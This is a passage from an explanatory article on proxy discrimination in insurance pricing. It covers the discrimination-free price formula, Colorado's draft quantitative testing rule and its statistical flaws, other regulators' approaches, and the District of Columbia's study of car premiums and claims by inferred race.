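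Côté and colleagues also calculate each customer's "proxy vulnerability", the unawareness price minus the discrimination-free price. In the invented portfolio, this is −60 dollars in area 1 and +60 in area 2. In Québec, they found that if regulators only required insurers to drop the credit score, most customers would get a modest rebate, but a minority could pay 15% to 30% too much by this standard. The researchers altered the insurer's prices to keep them confidential, so readers can't tell from the study whether the company's own prices were fair. The estimates of proxy vulnerability are still informative, because they compare prices that the researchers estimated from the claims data.

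### Does the cause matter?

Some researchers prefer to define proxy discrimination in terms of cause and effect. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to define direct and indirect discrimination. A later paper by Côté and colleagues gives an example in which credit history predicts claims only because income affects both. An insurer that ignored credit and income might overstate the effect of the vehicle model if people with poor credit tend to drive certain models. In their view, a factor belongs in a causal price only if it affects claims, and the price should reflect only that effect. The factor can be something people cannot control, such as age.

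The original formula uses no causal assumptions. Lindholm and colleagues reason that guessing someone's group from other data depends on correlation, whatever its cause. Many of the correlations in a portfolio also exist only because of whom the company happens to sell to. Insurers rarely know how dozens of factors affect one another, and they can rarely record everything relevant, such as a driver's state of mind. Lindholm and colleagues add that a rule limiting insurers to proven causes would leave fewer factors and make prices less accurate.

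The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the "aware" premium that Côté and colleagues use as their causal benchmark is the discrimination-free price. If the insurer observes every relevant common cause and some further assumptions hold, this price measures the direct effect of the rating factors on claims. Otherwise, the insurer can still calculate it but can't say that it charges only for causes. For example, the formula would still charge the 200 dollars for area 2 even if long commutes, not the area itself, caused the extra claims.

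Causal reasoning is more useful for deciding when to use the formula. Hardy (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, draws the protected attribute, several rating factors and the loss as points in a causal graph. Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026) report in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* that Araiza Iturria, Hardy and Marriott then used this approach to identify where the formula may be socially acceptable and where it may be inappropriate. In the portfolio, for instance, people might live in area 2 because of their group, or another cause, such as income, might influence both their group and where they live. The formula gives 500 and 700 dollars either way, but a regulator might reasonably treat the two cases differently.

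In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which the harmful practice is useful to the company at least partly because of its connection with the protected group. Pricing by area in the original portfolio fits this legal definition because area predicts claims partly by revealing group. The actuarial formula also measures the size of that part, which is 120 of the 320 dollars.

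The two definitions can disagree because the actuarial one doesn't require harm to a particular group. In the rearranged portfolio, area still stands in for group, but group b pays less than group a on average, so a lawyer would struggle to show that area pricing disproportionately harms group b. According to Côté and colleagues, Prince and Schwarcz also argue for treating credit scores as sensitive, because insurers' use of them burdens low-income and minority customers most. The formula doesn't determine which attributes are protected, so someone has to decide that before an insurer can use it.

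### Policies that last for decades

A car insurance premium covers one year's expected claims, but the price of long-term care insurance depends on how likely a customer is to become disabled, recover or die at each later age, so there is no single outcome Y to average. Lim and colleagues therefore estimate a separate rate for each change of state, such as from healthy to disabled. They include race when estimating each rate, average the rate over the policyholders' racial mix, and then calculate the premium from the averaged rates.

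A test of the method used data from a US survey of older adults from 1998 to 2020 and an invented policy that pays one dollar for every year of disability. Race was the third most important predictor, after age and years of education. The gap in premiums between racial groups was largest when the model used race, smaller when it did not, and smallest after the adjustment, but it did not close. The adjustment mainly narrowed the gap between Black and white customers, and hardly changed the gap between white customers and people of other races.

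Lim and colleagues attribute the remaining gap solely to the direct effects of the other factors. This causal claim is too strong, because education, wealth and self-rated health may themselves be proxies for things the survey did not record. Their study does show that the method can be used outside car insurance. Mistakes may also matter more there, because a customer with a long-term policy can keep paying for one for decades.

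### Objections to the formula

To remove only the proxy effect, an insurer must calculate μ(x, d), which requires knowing some people's race or sex. It may not collect this information, or may have promised not to use it. This is awkward but not contradictory, because the insurer needs the attribute to build the model but not to quote a price. Two customers with the same rating factors pay the same whatever their group.

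The insurer also doesn't need the attribute for every customer. Lindholm and colleagues show that it can estimate the price from a representative sample by weighting each record by P(D = d) / P(D = d | X = x). In area 1, a group a driver would count as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a driver and a group b driver as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 drivers. The 400 group a drivers then count as 250, as do the 100 group b drivers, and the weighted average cost is 500 dollars. But if the sample isn't representative, the correction can introduce a new bias. An insurer with no such data would have to infer race from names and addresses, which adds other errors.

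Any other direct test for proxying also requires data on the protected attribute. For example, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test that checks how a model's coefficients change when an analyst adds race. A regulator who forbids companies from holding this data therefore makes it harder to find out whether they are using the attribute indirectly.

**The prices depend on the weights.** In the portfolio, any fixed weights leave a 200-dollar difference between the areas, because area adds the same amount for both groups, so the weights change only the general level of prices. If the insurer gave group a all the weight, it would charge 400 and 600 dollars and fall 100,000 dollars short. The way it made up the shortfall would also affect the result. Adding 100 dollars to every premium would bring the prices back to 500 and 700, but raising every premium by 20% would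 give 480 and 720 and widen the gap between the groups' averages from 120 to 144 dollars.

The weights matter more when a factor affects the groups differently. Suppose area 2 added 100 dollars to the claims of group a and 300 to those of group b. With equal weights, the areas' prices would differ by 200 dollars, but with a weight of 20% on group b they would differ by only 140. If each insurer based the weights on its own customers, two companies could charge different prices for the same risk because their customers differed, which is close to the problem the formula was meant to solve. A regulator could avoid this by setting common weights, perhaps based on the general population. Several protected attributes require more choices, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes one way to combine the adjustments for each.

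**Competitors can undercut it.** Drivers in area 1 cost 440 dollars on average but pay 500, while those in area 2 cost 760 and pay 700. A rival that charged the unawareness price could win the drivers in area 1 without knowing anyone's group. An insurer is therefore unlikely to adopt the formula unless its rivals do too, at least where customers shop around. An examiner with data on areas and claims, but not on group, might also conclude that the company was undercharging area 2.

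**The most serious objection is that the formula keeps every other effect of area.** It treats the remaining 200 dollars as legitimate because drivers from both groups cost that much more in area 2. But suppose the city neglected the roads in area 2 because most of its residents belong to group b. Group a drivers there hit the same potholes, so the formula attributes the whole 200 dollars to area, and group b still pays 120 dollars more on average. The better the neglect predicts claims in both groups, the less of its effect the formula removes as a proxy for group.

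Supporters can reply that charging for bad roads doesn't require guessing anyone's group, and that an insurer shouldn't have to correct every injustice that affects its costs. This is a fair defence of charging for bad roads in general, but not of the way these roads became bad. Lindholm and colleagues leave that judgment to others, since they take it as given that law or social norms decide which factors are protected and which are permitted. A regulator who thinks group b shouldn't pay for the neglect would have to restrict the use of area itself.

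## How regulators turn the law into a statistical test

Whether the portfolio's area prices treat the two groups equally depends on whether area is an acceptable explanation for a price difference. Every statistical test for unfair discrimination needs a rule for which explanations are acceptable, and regulators and insurers argue mostly about that rule. Colorado's regulator has drafted a complete test, with a list of permitted explanations and numerical thresholds. Regulators in New York, the EU and the UK leave the choice of statistics to insurers.

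### Colorado's law and the 2023 draft

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, protects consumers from unfair discrimination on grounds that include race, religion, disability, sex and gender identity. It makes insurers responsible for testing their external consumer data and the models that use it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Prepares to Regulate AI and Big Data in Insurance*.

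Under the statute, an insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses external data that correlate with a protected attribute, this leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected group, and that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs.

The last condition has at least two plausible readings. Suppose area in the portfolio counted as external data. Group b pays 696 dollars on average and costs the insurer 760 in claims, so the insurer could argue that the group's higher prices don't exceed its higher costs. A critic could object to the proxy effect, because living in area 2 adds 200 dollars to a driver's claims but 320 to the price. The prices would be lawful under the insurer's reading but not under the critic's.

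The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft regulation of September 2023, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, set out a test for life insurers. The test covered race and ethnicity but no other protected attributes, and only insurers that used external data would have to run it. External data included credit history, shopping and social media habits, home ownership, education, court records and risk scores built from such information. Traditional data included prescription records, certain driving offenses, and the medical answers and income that applicants gave on the application. An insurer that used credit scores would therefore have to run the test, but one that only asked applicants about their income would not.

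The test had four steps.

1. **Estimate race.** The insurer would use BIFSG, which combines a person's first name, surname and address, with four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.
2. **Compare outcomes.** The insurer would fit one regression for approvals and another for the premium per $1,000 of cover. A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. Here it would compare each minority group with white customers. The insurer could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use, but nothing else.
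3. **Apply the thresholds.** Testing would end unless a difference had a p-value below .05, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 5% of the time if no real difference existed. It would also end if the approval gap was under 5 percentage points, or if the group's premium rate was less than 5% above the average for all policies.
4. **Look for the cause.** An insurer over either threshold would fit two more regressions for that outcome, using all its underwriting variables, external and traditional. The first would leave out race and the second would include it. The insurer would then compare the coefficients, the numbers that measure how much each external variable changes the outcome.

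If the coefficient of any external variable differed between the two regressions, the Division would deem that variable, and any model that used it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer would have to start fixing the problem immediately. The draft set no minimum for the difference, so a change in either direction would count, even in the third decimal place.

Although the statute refers to losses, no step used claims.

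### Which explanations the draft accepted

The second and third steps amount to conditional demographic parity with a tolerance of about 5%. The five controls are the allowed factors, and any difference they don't account for goes on to the fourth step.

The most obvious omission from the controls is health. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), the profession's public policy body in the US, asked how the Division had chosen the controls and thought health history would be an appropriate addition. Life insurers charge people with diabetes more, for example. If diabetes is more common in one group, that group will pay more on average even if the insurer's external data don't contribute to the difference. The insurer would then fail the first comparison because of a factor that the draft classed as traditional.

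The Division could answer that the first comparison is only a screen and that health enters in the fourth step. It also has a reason to keep the list of controls short. Each added control removes any price difference that works through it, and a long enough list would remove every difference. For example, the list already includes the amount of cover. Insurers often charge less per $1,000 on larger policies, and people with more money tend to buy larger policies, so controlling for the amount removes part of any price difference that comes from wealth. A broad screen is therefore defensible, but only if the step that follows can distinguish a proxy from an ordinary rating factor.

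The Academy also thought the draft's policy types were too broad. "Permanent" insurance would combine whole life, which has guaranteed terms, with universal life, which doesn't. It would also combine policies that require a full medical review with final-expense policies, which usually require much less review and which insurers price for different death rates. If two groups tend to buy different products, the regression could show a racial gap even if everyone who bought the same product paid the same price. The Academy suggested comparing people who applied for the same type of policy, since applicants choose the type themselves. This is sensible as long as sales agents don't steer some groups toward the expensive products.

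The Academy also objected that p-values depend heavily on the number of customers. Suppose an insurer approves 92% of white applicants and 86% of otherwise similar Black applicants. With 100 applicants in each group, this six-point gap is not statistically significant, and testing ends. With 1,000 in each group, it is highly significant. With 50,000 in each, even a half-point gap would be significant. The five-point threshold keeps a large insurer from failing over a trivial gap, but under the draft a small insurer can still pass despite a serious one. The Academy said that small companies and fraternal insurers, which sell to members of an association, were likely to have too few applicants of each race.

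BIFSG makes errors about individuals, and the Academy pointed out that its results also vary with how an insurer applies it. One company might use the 2010 census and another the 2020 census, or one might assign each person to the most likely category while another keeps the probabilities for all the categories. The Academy warned that these choices could lead to different conclusions about whether an insurer was discriminating.

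### Why the coefficient comparison misses proxies

The Academy objected to the fourth step on mathematical grounds. A regression estimates all its coefficients jointly, so adding a variable often changes the coefficients of the others. A rule that treats every such change as discrimination will therefore flag variables that are not discriminatory.

The portfolio reveals a more basic flaw. A proxy effect depends on how rating factors and group relate to claims, but the draft's regressions explain premiums. Let A be 1 for drivers in area 2 and 0 for drivers in area 1, and let B be 1 for drivers in group b and 0 for drivers in group a. An insurer that charges the unawareness price uses this formula:

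price = 440 + 320A

If an analyst adds group to a regression of these prices, the result is:

price = 440 + 320A + 0B

Area already explains every price exactly, so including group doesn't change the coefficient of area. It stays at 320 dollars and the insurer passes, even though 120 of those dollars are the proxy effect.

A regression of claims gives a different answer. Without group, it is:

claims = 440 + 320A

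With group, it becomes:

claims = 400 + 200A + 200B

The coefficient of area falls from 320 to 200, and the difference is the proxy effect. A standard formula for the effect of leaving out a variable explains the contrast:

coefficient without group = coefficient with group + (effect of group × difference between the areas in group b's share)

For claims, this is 320 = 200 + 200 × 0.6. For prices, it is 320 = 320 + 0 × 0.6. If an insurer never uses group, the last term is zero, however well area predicts group. This also holds with a hundred rating factors, as long as the regression reproduces the insurer's pricing formula exactly.

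The table applies the draft's premium test to the four tariffs from earlier sections, treating area as external data and ignoring the other controls.

| Tariff | Group b's average price compared with the overall average | Area coefficient without group | Area coefficient with group | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Best-estimate price | +27% | 320 | 200 | Fails |
| Unawareness price | +16% | 320 | 320 | Passes at the fourth step |
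| Discrimination-free price | +10% | 200 | 200 | Passes at the fourth step |
| Flat price | 0% | 0 | 0 | Passes at the first threshold |

The test detects only the best-estimate price, under which the insurer openly charges by group. It can't distinguish the unawareness price from the discrimination-free price, although the purpose of a test for proxies is to separate them.

The test can also fail an insurer that has no proxy effect. Suppose an external score takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and 100 customers have each value. The insurer charges them 400, 500 and 800 dollars respectively, which is exactly what customers with each score cost, whichever group they belong to. Group b makes up 10% of customers with a score of 0, 20% of those with a score of 1 and 90% of those with a score of 2. Group b's average price is about 26% above the overall average, so the insurer has to take the fourth step.

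If the analyst enters the score as an ordinary number, the regression fits a straight line to prices that don't lie on one. The score's coefficient is 200 dollars per point without group and 180 with it, because group accounts for some of the bend in the prices, so the score fails. If the analyst instead gives each value of the score its own coefficient, the regression fits the prices perfectly, adding group changes no coefficient, and the score passes. The draft didn't specify which method to use. Insurers often multiply rating factors together, so a simple linear regression will rarely match their prices exactly.

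Logistic regression, the method the draft required for yes-or-no decisions, creates another problem for the approval test. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each has strong credit. An insurer approves 90% of group a's applicants with strong credit and 75% of those with weak credit. In group b it approves 50% and 25%. Strong credit triples the odds of approval in both groups, from 3 approvals per denial to 9 in group a, and from one third to 1 in group b. But if the analyst ignores group, the approval rates are 70% for strong credit and 50% for weak credit, so strong credit appears to multiply the odds by only 2.33. Adding group therefore changes the coefficient of credit, even though credit is unrelated to group. The insurer treats the two groups differently, but the test would wrongly identify the credit score as the problem.

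Regulators could fix this by testing claims instead of premiums in the regression and setting a minimum size for a change in a coefficient to count. Car insurers could run this test with the claims records they already use for pricing. Life insurers would find it harder because few of their recent customers have died, so they would need older data or estimates of mortality. They would also need to allow for chance, since a coefficient based on few deaths may change a lot at random. A test of premiums avoids these difficulties, but it omits the comparison with losses that the statute calls for.

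### The life insurers' counter-draft and the missing rule

In 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association, offered Colorado its own draft. According to comments from the American Academy of Actuaries (2024), the draft kept an initial screen followed by a search for the responsible variables, but gave insurers more freedom in how to infer race. The Academy liked this flexibility and suggested that insurers could use several methods and consider a range of results.

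Using several methods is better statistical practice than relying on one, but an insurer that may choose its method after seeing the results can choose one it passes. A rule could prevent this by requiring insurers to report every method they tried.

The Academy also had doubts about the counter-draft's formula, which compared a "model outcome" between groups after applying controls. If that outcome were a risk score that already accounted for age, for example, the insurer would adjust for age twice. The Academy asked whether "model outcome" meant the algorithm's own result. It wanted the search to identify variables that contributed "materially" to unfair discrimination, rather than follow the 2023 draft's rule that any difference counts. It also asked how insurers could fix a problem other than by removing variables.

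More broadly, the Academy questioned whether Colorado had enough data. Life insurance is voluntary, so not everyone applies, and an insurer would have to divide its Colorado applicants by product and type of medical review as well as by race. The Academy doubted that insurers needed to start with a regression, and wanted someone to check first whether there were enough applications to produce a statistically significant result. If there weren't, many insurers would pass because the test was too weak to detect a difference.

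Colorado has still not adopted a testing rule, although the 2023 draft would have required the first results by April 1, 2024. Regulation 10-1-1, which is in force, requires insurers to govern and document their use of external data and to report on it every year. It first applied to life insurers, and the Division extended it to private car and health insurers in 2025. These insurers had to file interim reports by December 1 of that year on their progress, difficulties and expected completion dates, according to ResourcePro's *New Colorado Bulletin Clarifies Reporting Rules for Auto & Health Insurers*.

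Regulation 10-1-1 also requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in the annual report, although the state hasn't decided what the testing should be. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from including this description in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but the Division said it expected the description in later reports. The Division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, and removed the end date. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers, and lasts for each type of insurance until the Division adopts testing rules for it. Insurers must still meet the other reporting requirements.

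Five years after the law passed, Colorado insurers had to show regulators how they supervise their models but not how those models affect different races. The statute still bans unfair discrimination, but without an official test, an insurer can't be sure that a racial gap it finds is lawful, and a regulator who objects to the gap has no agreed measure to cite.

### How other regulators handle the same choice

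Other regulators have mostly avoided Colorado's technical problems by not prescribing a formula. They differ in what they let an insurer use as an explanation.

| Rule | What can justify a gap between groups | Closest fairness criterion | Required test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2023 draft | Five controls at first, then all underwriting variables | Conditional demographic parity, followed by an attempted check for proxies | Yes, with thresholds |
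| New York's 2024 letter | A legitimate, lawful and fair reason, if no less discriminatory method would do | Conditional demographic parity, with the allowed factors argued case by case | Three steps, but no required statistic |
| NAIC model bulletin and 2026 supplement | Whatever state law accepts, usually a difference in expected cost | Actuarial fairness in most states | None |
| EU and UK discrimination law | A legitimate aim pursued by proportionate means, with stricter rules for some attributes | Conditional demographic parity, with the allowed factors argued case by case | None |

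New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. The letter covers underwriting and pricing with external data or AI, and describes a three-step assessment. The insurer first checks whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on a protected class. If it finds such an effect, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it has an explanation, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs, and switch if it finds one.

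These steps closely follow the federal disparate-impact test for housing, but under that test a claimant has to find the disparity and propose the alternative. New York's department expects the insurer to do all of this itself, before anyone complains.

At the first step, the portfolio's insurer would find the 192-dollar gap. At the second, it could explain that drivers in area 2 cost more. At the third, it might find that mileage data explained the difference between the groups, or it might consider the discrimination-free price, which would reduce the gap to 120 dollars. The insurer would probably object that this price is less accurate and that rivals could undercut it. The letter sets no limit on how much accuracy an insurer must give up, so the regulator would decide whether to accept that objection.

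The letter lists several statistics an insurer might use and encourages insurers to use more than one, but it sets no pass mark. The choice of statistic affects how serious a gap looks. For the insurer that approves 92% of white applicants and 86% of Black applicants, the adverse impact ratio, which is the Black approval rate divided by the white one, is 0.93. That is well above 0.8, the level below which US employment agencies see a warning sign. But the odds of denial are about 1.9 times as high for Black applicants, and the six-point gap in approval rates would exceed the five-point threshold in Colorado's draft. New York's approach is better at letting an insurer give a good reason for a gap, but it leaves room for the insurer to report the statistic that makes the gap look smallest.

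**The NAIC and its member states.** The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, for individual states to issue as their own. The NAIC lists Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin among the adopters. In its February 2024 version, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, the Connecticut Insurance Department reminds companies that decisions made with AI must comply with existing laws, including those on unfair discrimination. The bulletin describes how an insurer should govern its AI systems but does not redefine unfair discrimination, so in most states an insurer can still defend a price difference by showing a difference in expected cost.

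The NAIC has since been developing a questionnaire to help examiners check whether insurers govern their systems as the bulletin expects. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026, some during scheduled examinations and others as a separate inquiry, according to the minutes of an August meeting (NAIC, 2026). Colorado, Connecticut and California are among them. The questionnaire is not a law, a rating system or a certification, as PYMNTS notes in *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). The working group planned two rounds of public comment and aimed to adopt a final version at its fall meeting.

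A September 2026 draft of the questionnaire, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four parts, which cover how many AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them, the details of its high-risk models, and the data behind them. Insurers must say whether a model uses race, income, education, telematics or the demographics of a customer's area. For each high-risk model, they must describe how they test its output for problems such as inaccuracy and unfair discrimination, and give the date of the last test. They don't have to use a particular measure or meet a threshold.

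An insurer could therefore answer fully without comparing prices by race. The insurer also sets its own criteria for which models are high-risk. The supplement defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as one that harms a consumer in a way that violates existing insurance standards. A price that burdens one group but matches that group's costs would usually not count as an adverse outcome, because most states' standards accept it.

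The supplement is also broader because it treats generalized linear models, the standard pricing tool, as a form of machine learning that can lead to unfair discrimination. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported the wider scope on September 17. The change is sensible because a regression can turn area into a proxy for race just as well as a neural network can, and the portfolio's unawareness price needs only one rating factor.

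At the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best told regulators that insurers asked about AI governance most consistently answered that a human was in the loop. Human review helps with a mistaken decision about one customer, but it is little use against proxy discrimination because a reviewer who sees one application at a time can't see that prices differ between groups.

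Some states may go further than the NAIC. Connecticut wanted insurers to keep testing their systems and to have ways of halting unauthorized AI actions, Rodriguez reported on December 4, 2026, in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. Requiring repeated tests would help catch models whose effects change over time, but it doesn't by itself determine which gaps between groups are acceptable. California is at an earlier stage. Its insurance department was asking insurers how they use AI, seeking public comments and planning a workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The District of Columbia's regulator did its own study comparing car insurers' results by race.

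**The European Union.** EU law bans insurers outright from using some factors, such as a customer's sex, to justify price differences. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality prohibits indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. An insurer could justify pricing by area if it showed that it needed area to estimate costs, but a court might be less sympathetic if the insurer could have used mileage instead.

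The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The category does not include systems for car and home insurance. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Under strict safeguards, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct such bias. This makes it easier for insurers to get the data they need to test for proxies. But the Act contains no formula for fairness and relies on other EU laws to define discrimination.

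These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. For AI in other kinds of insurance, Imsirovic noted that the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, favors governance in proportion to the risk. This is close to the NAIC's approach.

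**The United Kingdom.** Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test for indirect discrimination, under which a practice must be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act lets insurers take account of age and disability if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source, but it has no such exception for race. In July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how insurers treat customers, introduced a Consumer Duty that requires firms to offer fair value and monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others.

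Monitoring by group goes beyond the traditional American cost standard because a firm has to examine results across groups even when its prices follow costs. But the authority has set no statistic or threshold for racial differences in premiums. It also doesn't require insurers to record customers' ethnicity, so an insurer that prices by area may not know whether one ethnic group is paying more.

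## What studies of prices and claims by race have found

Most insurers don't record their customers' race, so few studies compare what racial groups pay with what their claims cost. In November 2024 the insurance regulator in Washington, D.C., published one for car insurance. It found that Black drivers paid 46% more than white drivers on average, and that their claims cost insurers 138% more. Insurers and consumer groups both said the results supported their positions. Neither figure shows how much of the price difference arises because rating factors stand in for race. The Federal Trade Commission tried to measure that for credit scores in 2007.

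### The District of Columbia's examination

The regulator, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), had already approved the rates it planned to study. An earlier review of insurers' pricing models had found nothing that would directly introduce bias, but it could not show whether ordinary rating factors, taken together, left one race paying more. DISB therefore required every company that sold private car insurance in the District to supply data, and 23 insurers did (DISB, 2024).

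DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* covers 2019 to 2021 and focuses on policies with one driver and one car, which account for 64% of the District's car policies and 54% of the premiums. This avoids comparing a single driver with a family that insures three cars. The consulting firm O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing used BIFSG to assign each policyholder the most likely race, which inevitably puts some people in the wrong group.

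To compare premiums with claims, the consultants used only policies for which the insurers' records linked the two. They also excluded policies written after 2020, because many claims on those were still open. This left 237,595 policies, labeled "linked" in the table.

| Inferred race | Average premium, all policies ($) | Average premium, linked policies ($) | Average claims, linked policies ($) | Loss ratio |
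|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 705 | 710 | 256 | 0.36 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 722 | 735 | 280 | 0.38 |
| Hispanic | 849 | 859 | 370 | 0.43 |
| Black | 1,031 | 1,024 | 612 | 0.60 |

Among the linked policies, Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much in premiums as white drivers and cost insurers 2.38 times as much in claims. Insurers paid out about 60 cents in claims per dollar of premium for Black drivers and 36 cents for white drivers, so the loss ratio was about 1.65 times as high for Black drivers.

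The prices therefore fail two machine-learning tests of fairness, in opposite directions. Demographic parity requires equal average premiums, and Black drivers paid $314 more on average. Calibration within groups requires premiums, after an allowance for expenses, to match each group's claims, and by that test white drivers paid too much. The portfolio's area price has the same pattern. Group b pays 1.38 times as much as group a but costs the insurer 1.73 times as much.

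Equalizing either average premiums or loss ratios between Black and white drivers would have widened the gap in the other. If insurers had left white drivers' premiums alone and raised Black drivers' premiums until the loss ratios matched, Black drivers would have paid about $1,690 on average, about $670 more than they did. If insurers had instead charged both groups the same average premium, Black drivers' loss ratio would have been 2.38 times white drivers' instead of 1.65 times.

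Expenses could explain some of the difference in loss ratios, but not all of it. Issuing a policy costs roughly the same whatever the premium, so expenses take a larger share of a small premium and leave less for claims. But Black drivers' claims cost $355 more per policy and their premiums were only $314 higher, so the extra premium wouldn't have covered the extra claims even if expenses had been the same on every policy.

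One possible cause is the District's law, which forbids insurers from setting prices by territory. If Black drivers tend to live where accidents or thefts are more common, the ban would keep their premiums below their expected cost, much as the flat price does for group b. DISB didn't publish losses by neighborhood, so its report doesn't show whether this is true.

The averages also don't show whether Black and white drivers who pay the same premium have the same average claims, as sufficiency requires. Suppose that customers of any race who pay $500 average $150 in claims, and those who pay $1,500 average $900. The loss ratio is then 0.30 at the lower premium and 0.60 at the higher one. A group that buys more of the expensive policies will have a higher loss ratio, even though race makes no difference at either price. DISB would have to compare the claims of Black and white drivers within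 narrow premium bands to test for sufficiency.

### A definition with three blanks

DISB did not expect premiums to be equal. Its report calls the distribution of premiums "racially equitable" if the difference between racial groups' average premiums is small enough after accounting for allowed factors. This is conditional demographic parity, but the report puts "the difference", "small enough" and "allowed factors" in square brackets for a regulator to define.

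DISB measured the difference with a linear regression because the method is simple and widely used. Repeating the analysis with the logarithm of the premium, which suits tariffs that multiply rating factors together, gave much the same result.

DISB deliberately set no threshold for an acceptable gap. Colorado's draft had set one at 5%, but DISB said it only wanted to take a first measurement. It did suggest possible rules for later. Insurers with a gap above the median could have to take action, or the regulator could set a maximum gap and lower it each year. A median rule would be odd on its own, since about half of all insurers would be above the median however small their gaps were.

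DISB described three ways a factor could qualify as allowed. The first is to have a "rational explanation", which DISB, following the NAIC, takes to mean a plausible account, understandable to an ordinary consumer, of how the factor contributes to losses. The account doesn't have to prove causation. A factor also qualifies if nobody expects it to be strongly correlated with race, as with gender. A factor correlated with both race and claims could qualify by passing a "balancing test", if its contribution to predicting claims outweighs its role as a proxy for race. DISB had not designed such a test when it wrote the report.

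A factor can have a rational explanation and still act as a proxy for race. DISB holds up driving record as an example of a reasonable factor, and it helps to explain the gap because Black drivers in the data have more violations and at-fault accidents. But DISB says it can't tell whether the violations reflect how people drive or how the police enforce the law. If officers stop Black drivers more often for the same driving, a surcharge for violations that most consumers would find sensible will partly be a surcharge for race.

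### What the controls explain, and what they leave out

Before any controls, the regression gives a gap of $325 between Black and white drivers. The gap falls to $295 after DISB accounts for a few factors, including the driver's age, driving record and the age of the car. It falls to $271 after DISB adds marital status, coverage limits, policy year, whether the car is new and whether the driver's insurance had ever lapsed. Together, these factors explain only about a sixth of the original gap.

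The remaining $271 is the gap left after accounting for the factors that DISB both allowed and had data on, not the amount that insurers charge people for being Black. DISB points out that an insurer's rating plan fully determines each premium and never mentions race, so the gap would disappear if the regression included every factor in every plan. DISB had no data on credit scores, on discounts for home ownership or education, or on the value of the car. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024), a letter commenting on the draft, adds to this list the size of the deductible, annual mileage and whether the policy covers damage to the driver's own car or only liability to others.

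That last omission matters because a policy that also pays for the driver's own car costs more and produces more claims, so a difference in how often the groups buy such cover could affect both the premium gap and the loss ratios. The Academy also thought some of the categories were too coarse. DISB sorted driving records into three levels, for example, while insurers usually add a surcharge for each accident or conviction. If Black drivers in the middle category have more incidents each, the regression will attribute some of the resulting surcharges to race.

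The controls didn't include the insurer either, which makes sense because DISB wanted to know whether similar drivers pay similar prices across the whole market. But the gap could then arise even if every company charged similar Black and white customers the same, if Black drivers were more likely to buy from expensive companies. How people shop may matter. In the report, quotes from agents were lower and had a smaller racial gap than quotes from other sales channels, such as websites, but Black consumers were less likely to get their quotes from agents. DISB promised not to publish data on individual companies, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap lies within companies and how much between them.

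DISB analyzed claims separately because it had no record of drivers' claims from before 2019 or with other insurers. It used 84,565 pairs of consecutive policies to estimate how a claim in one period affected the same driver's premium in the next. Each claim raised the next premium by about $30, and the increase was nearly the same for Black drivers ($28.83) and white drivers ($27.52). More than 80% of drivers in every racial group had no claims, so DISB concluded that these increases couldn't explain much of the $271 difference.

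The conclusion is right about surcharges for recent claims, but it provides little evidence about whether the premium gap reflects expected cost. Insurers predict claims from age, driving record, credit and other factors, so the premium already includes most of the price of risk before the first claim. Among the linked policies, average claims differed by more than premiums did. If expected cost were one of the allowed factors, the premium gap might well disappear or even reverse.

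The same analysis found that Black drivers paid about $35 more in the next period than white drivers with the same previous premium and number of claims. Most of this difference probably reflects the existing gap in premiums rather than the new charge at every renewal that DISB's term "Black penalty" suggests. In this regression, a driver who paid $100 more last time pays only about $91 more this time. A constant gap of $326 would therefore appear as a race effect of about $31.

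### How insurers and consumer groups read the results

In a statement quoted by the trade publication Carrier Management, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) said that the groups with higher premiums also had more accidents, claims and losses. The table supports this for losses, since the four groups rank in the same order by average premium and by average claims. NAMIC (2024) called the methodology flawed but said that the study still did not support the idea that insurers discriminate unfairly against protected groups.

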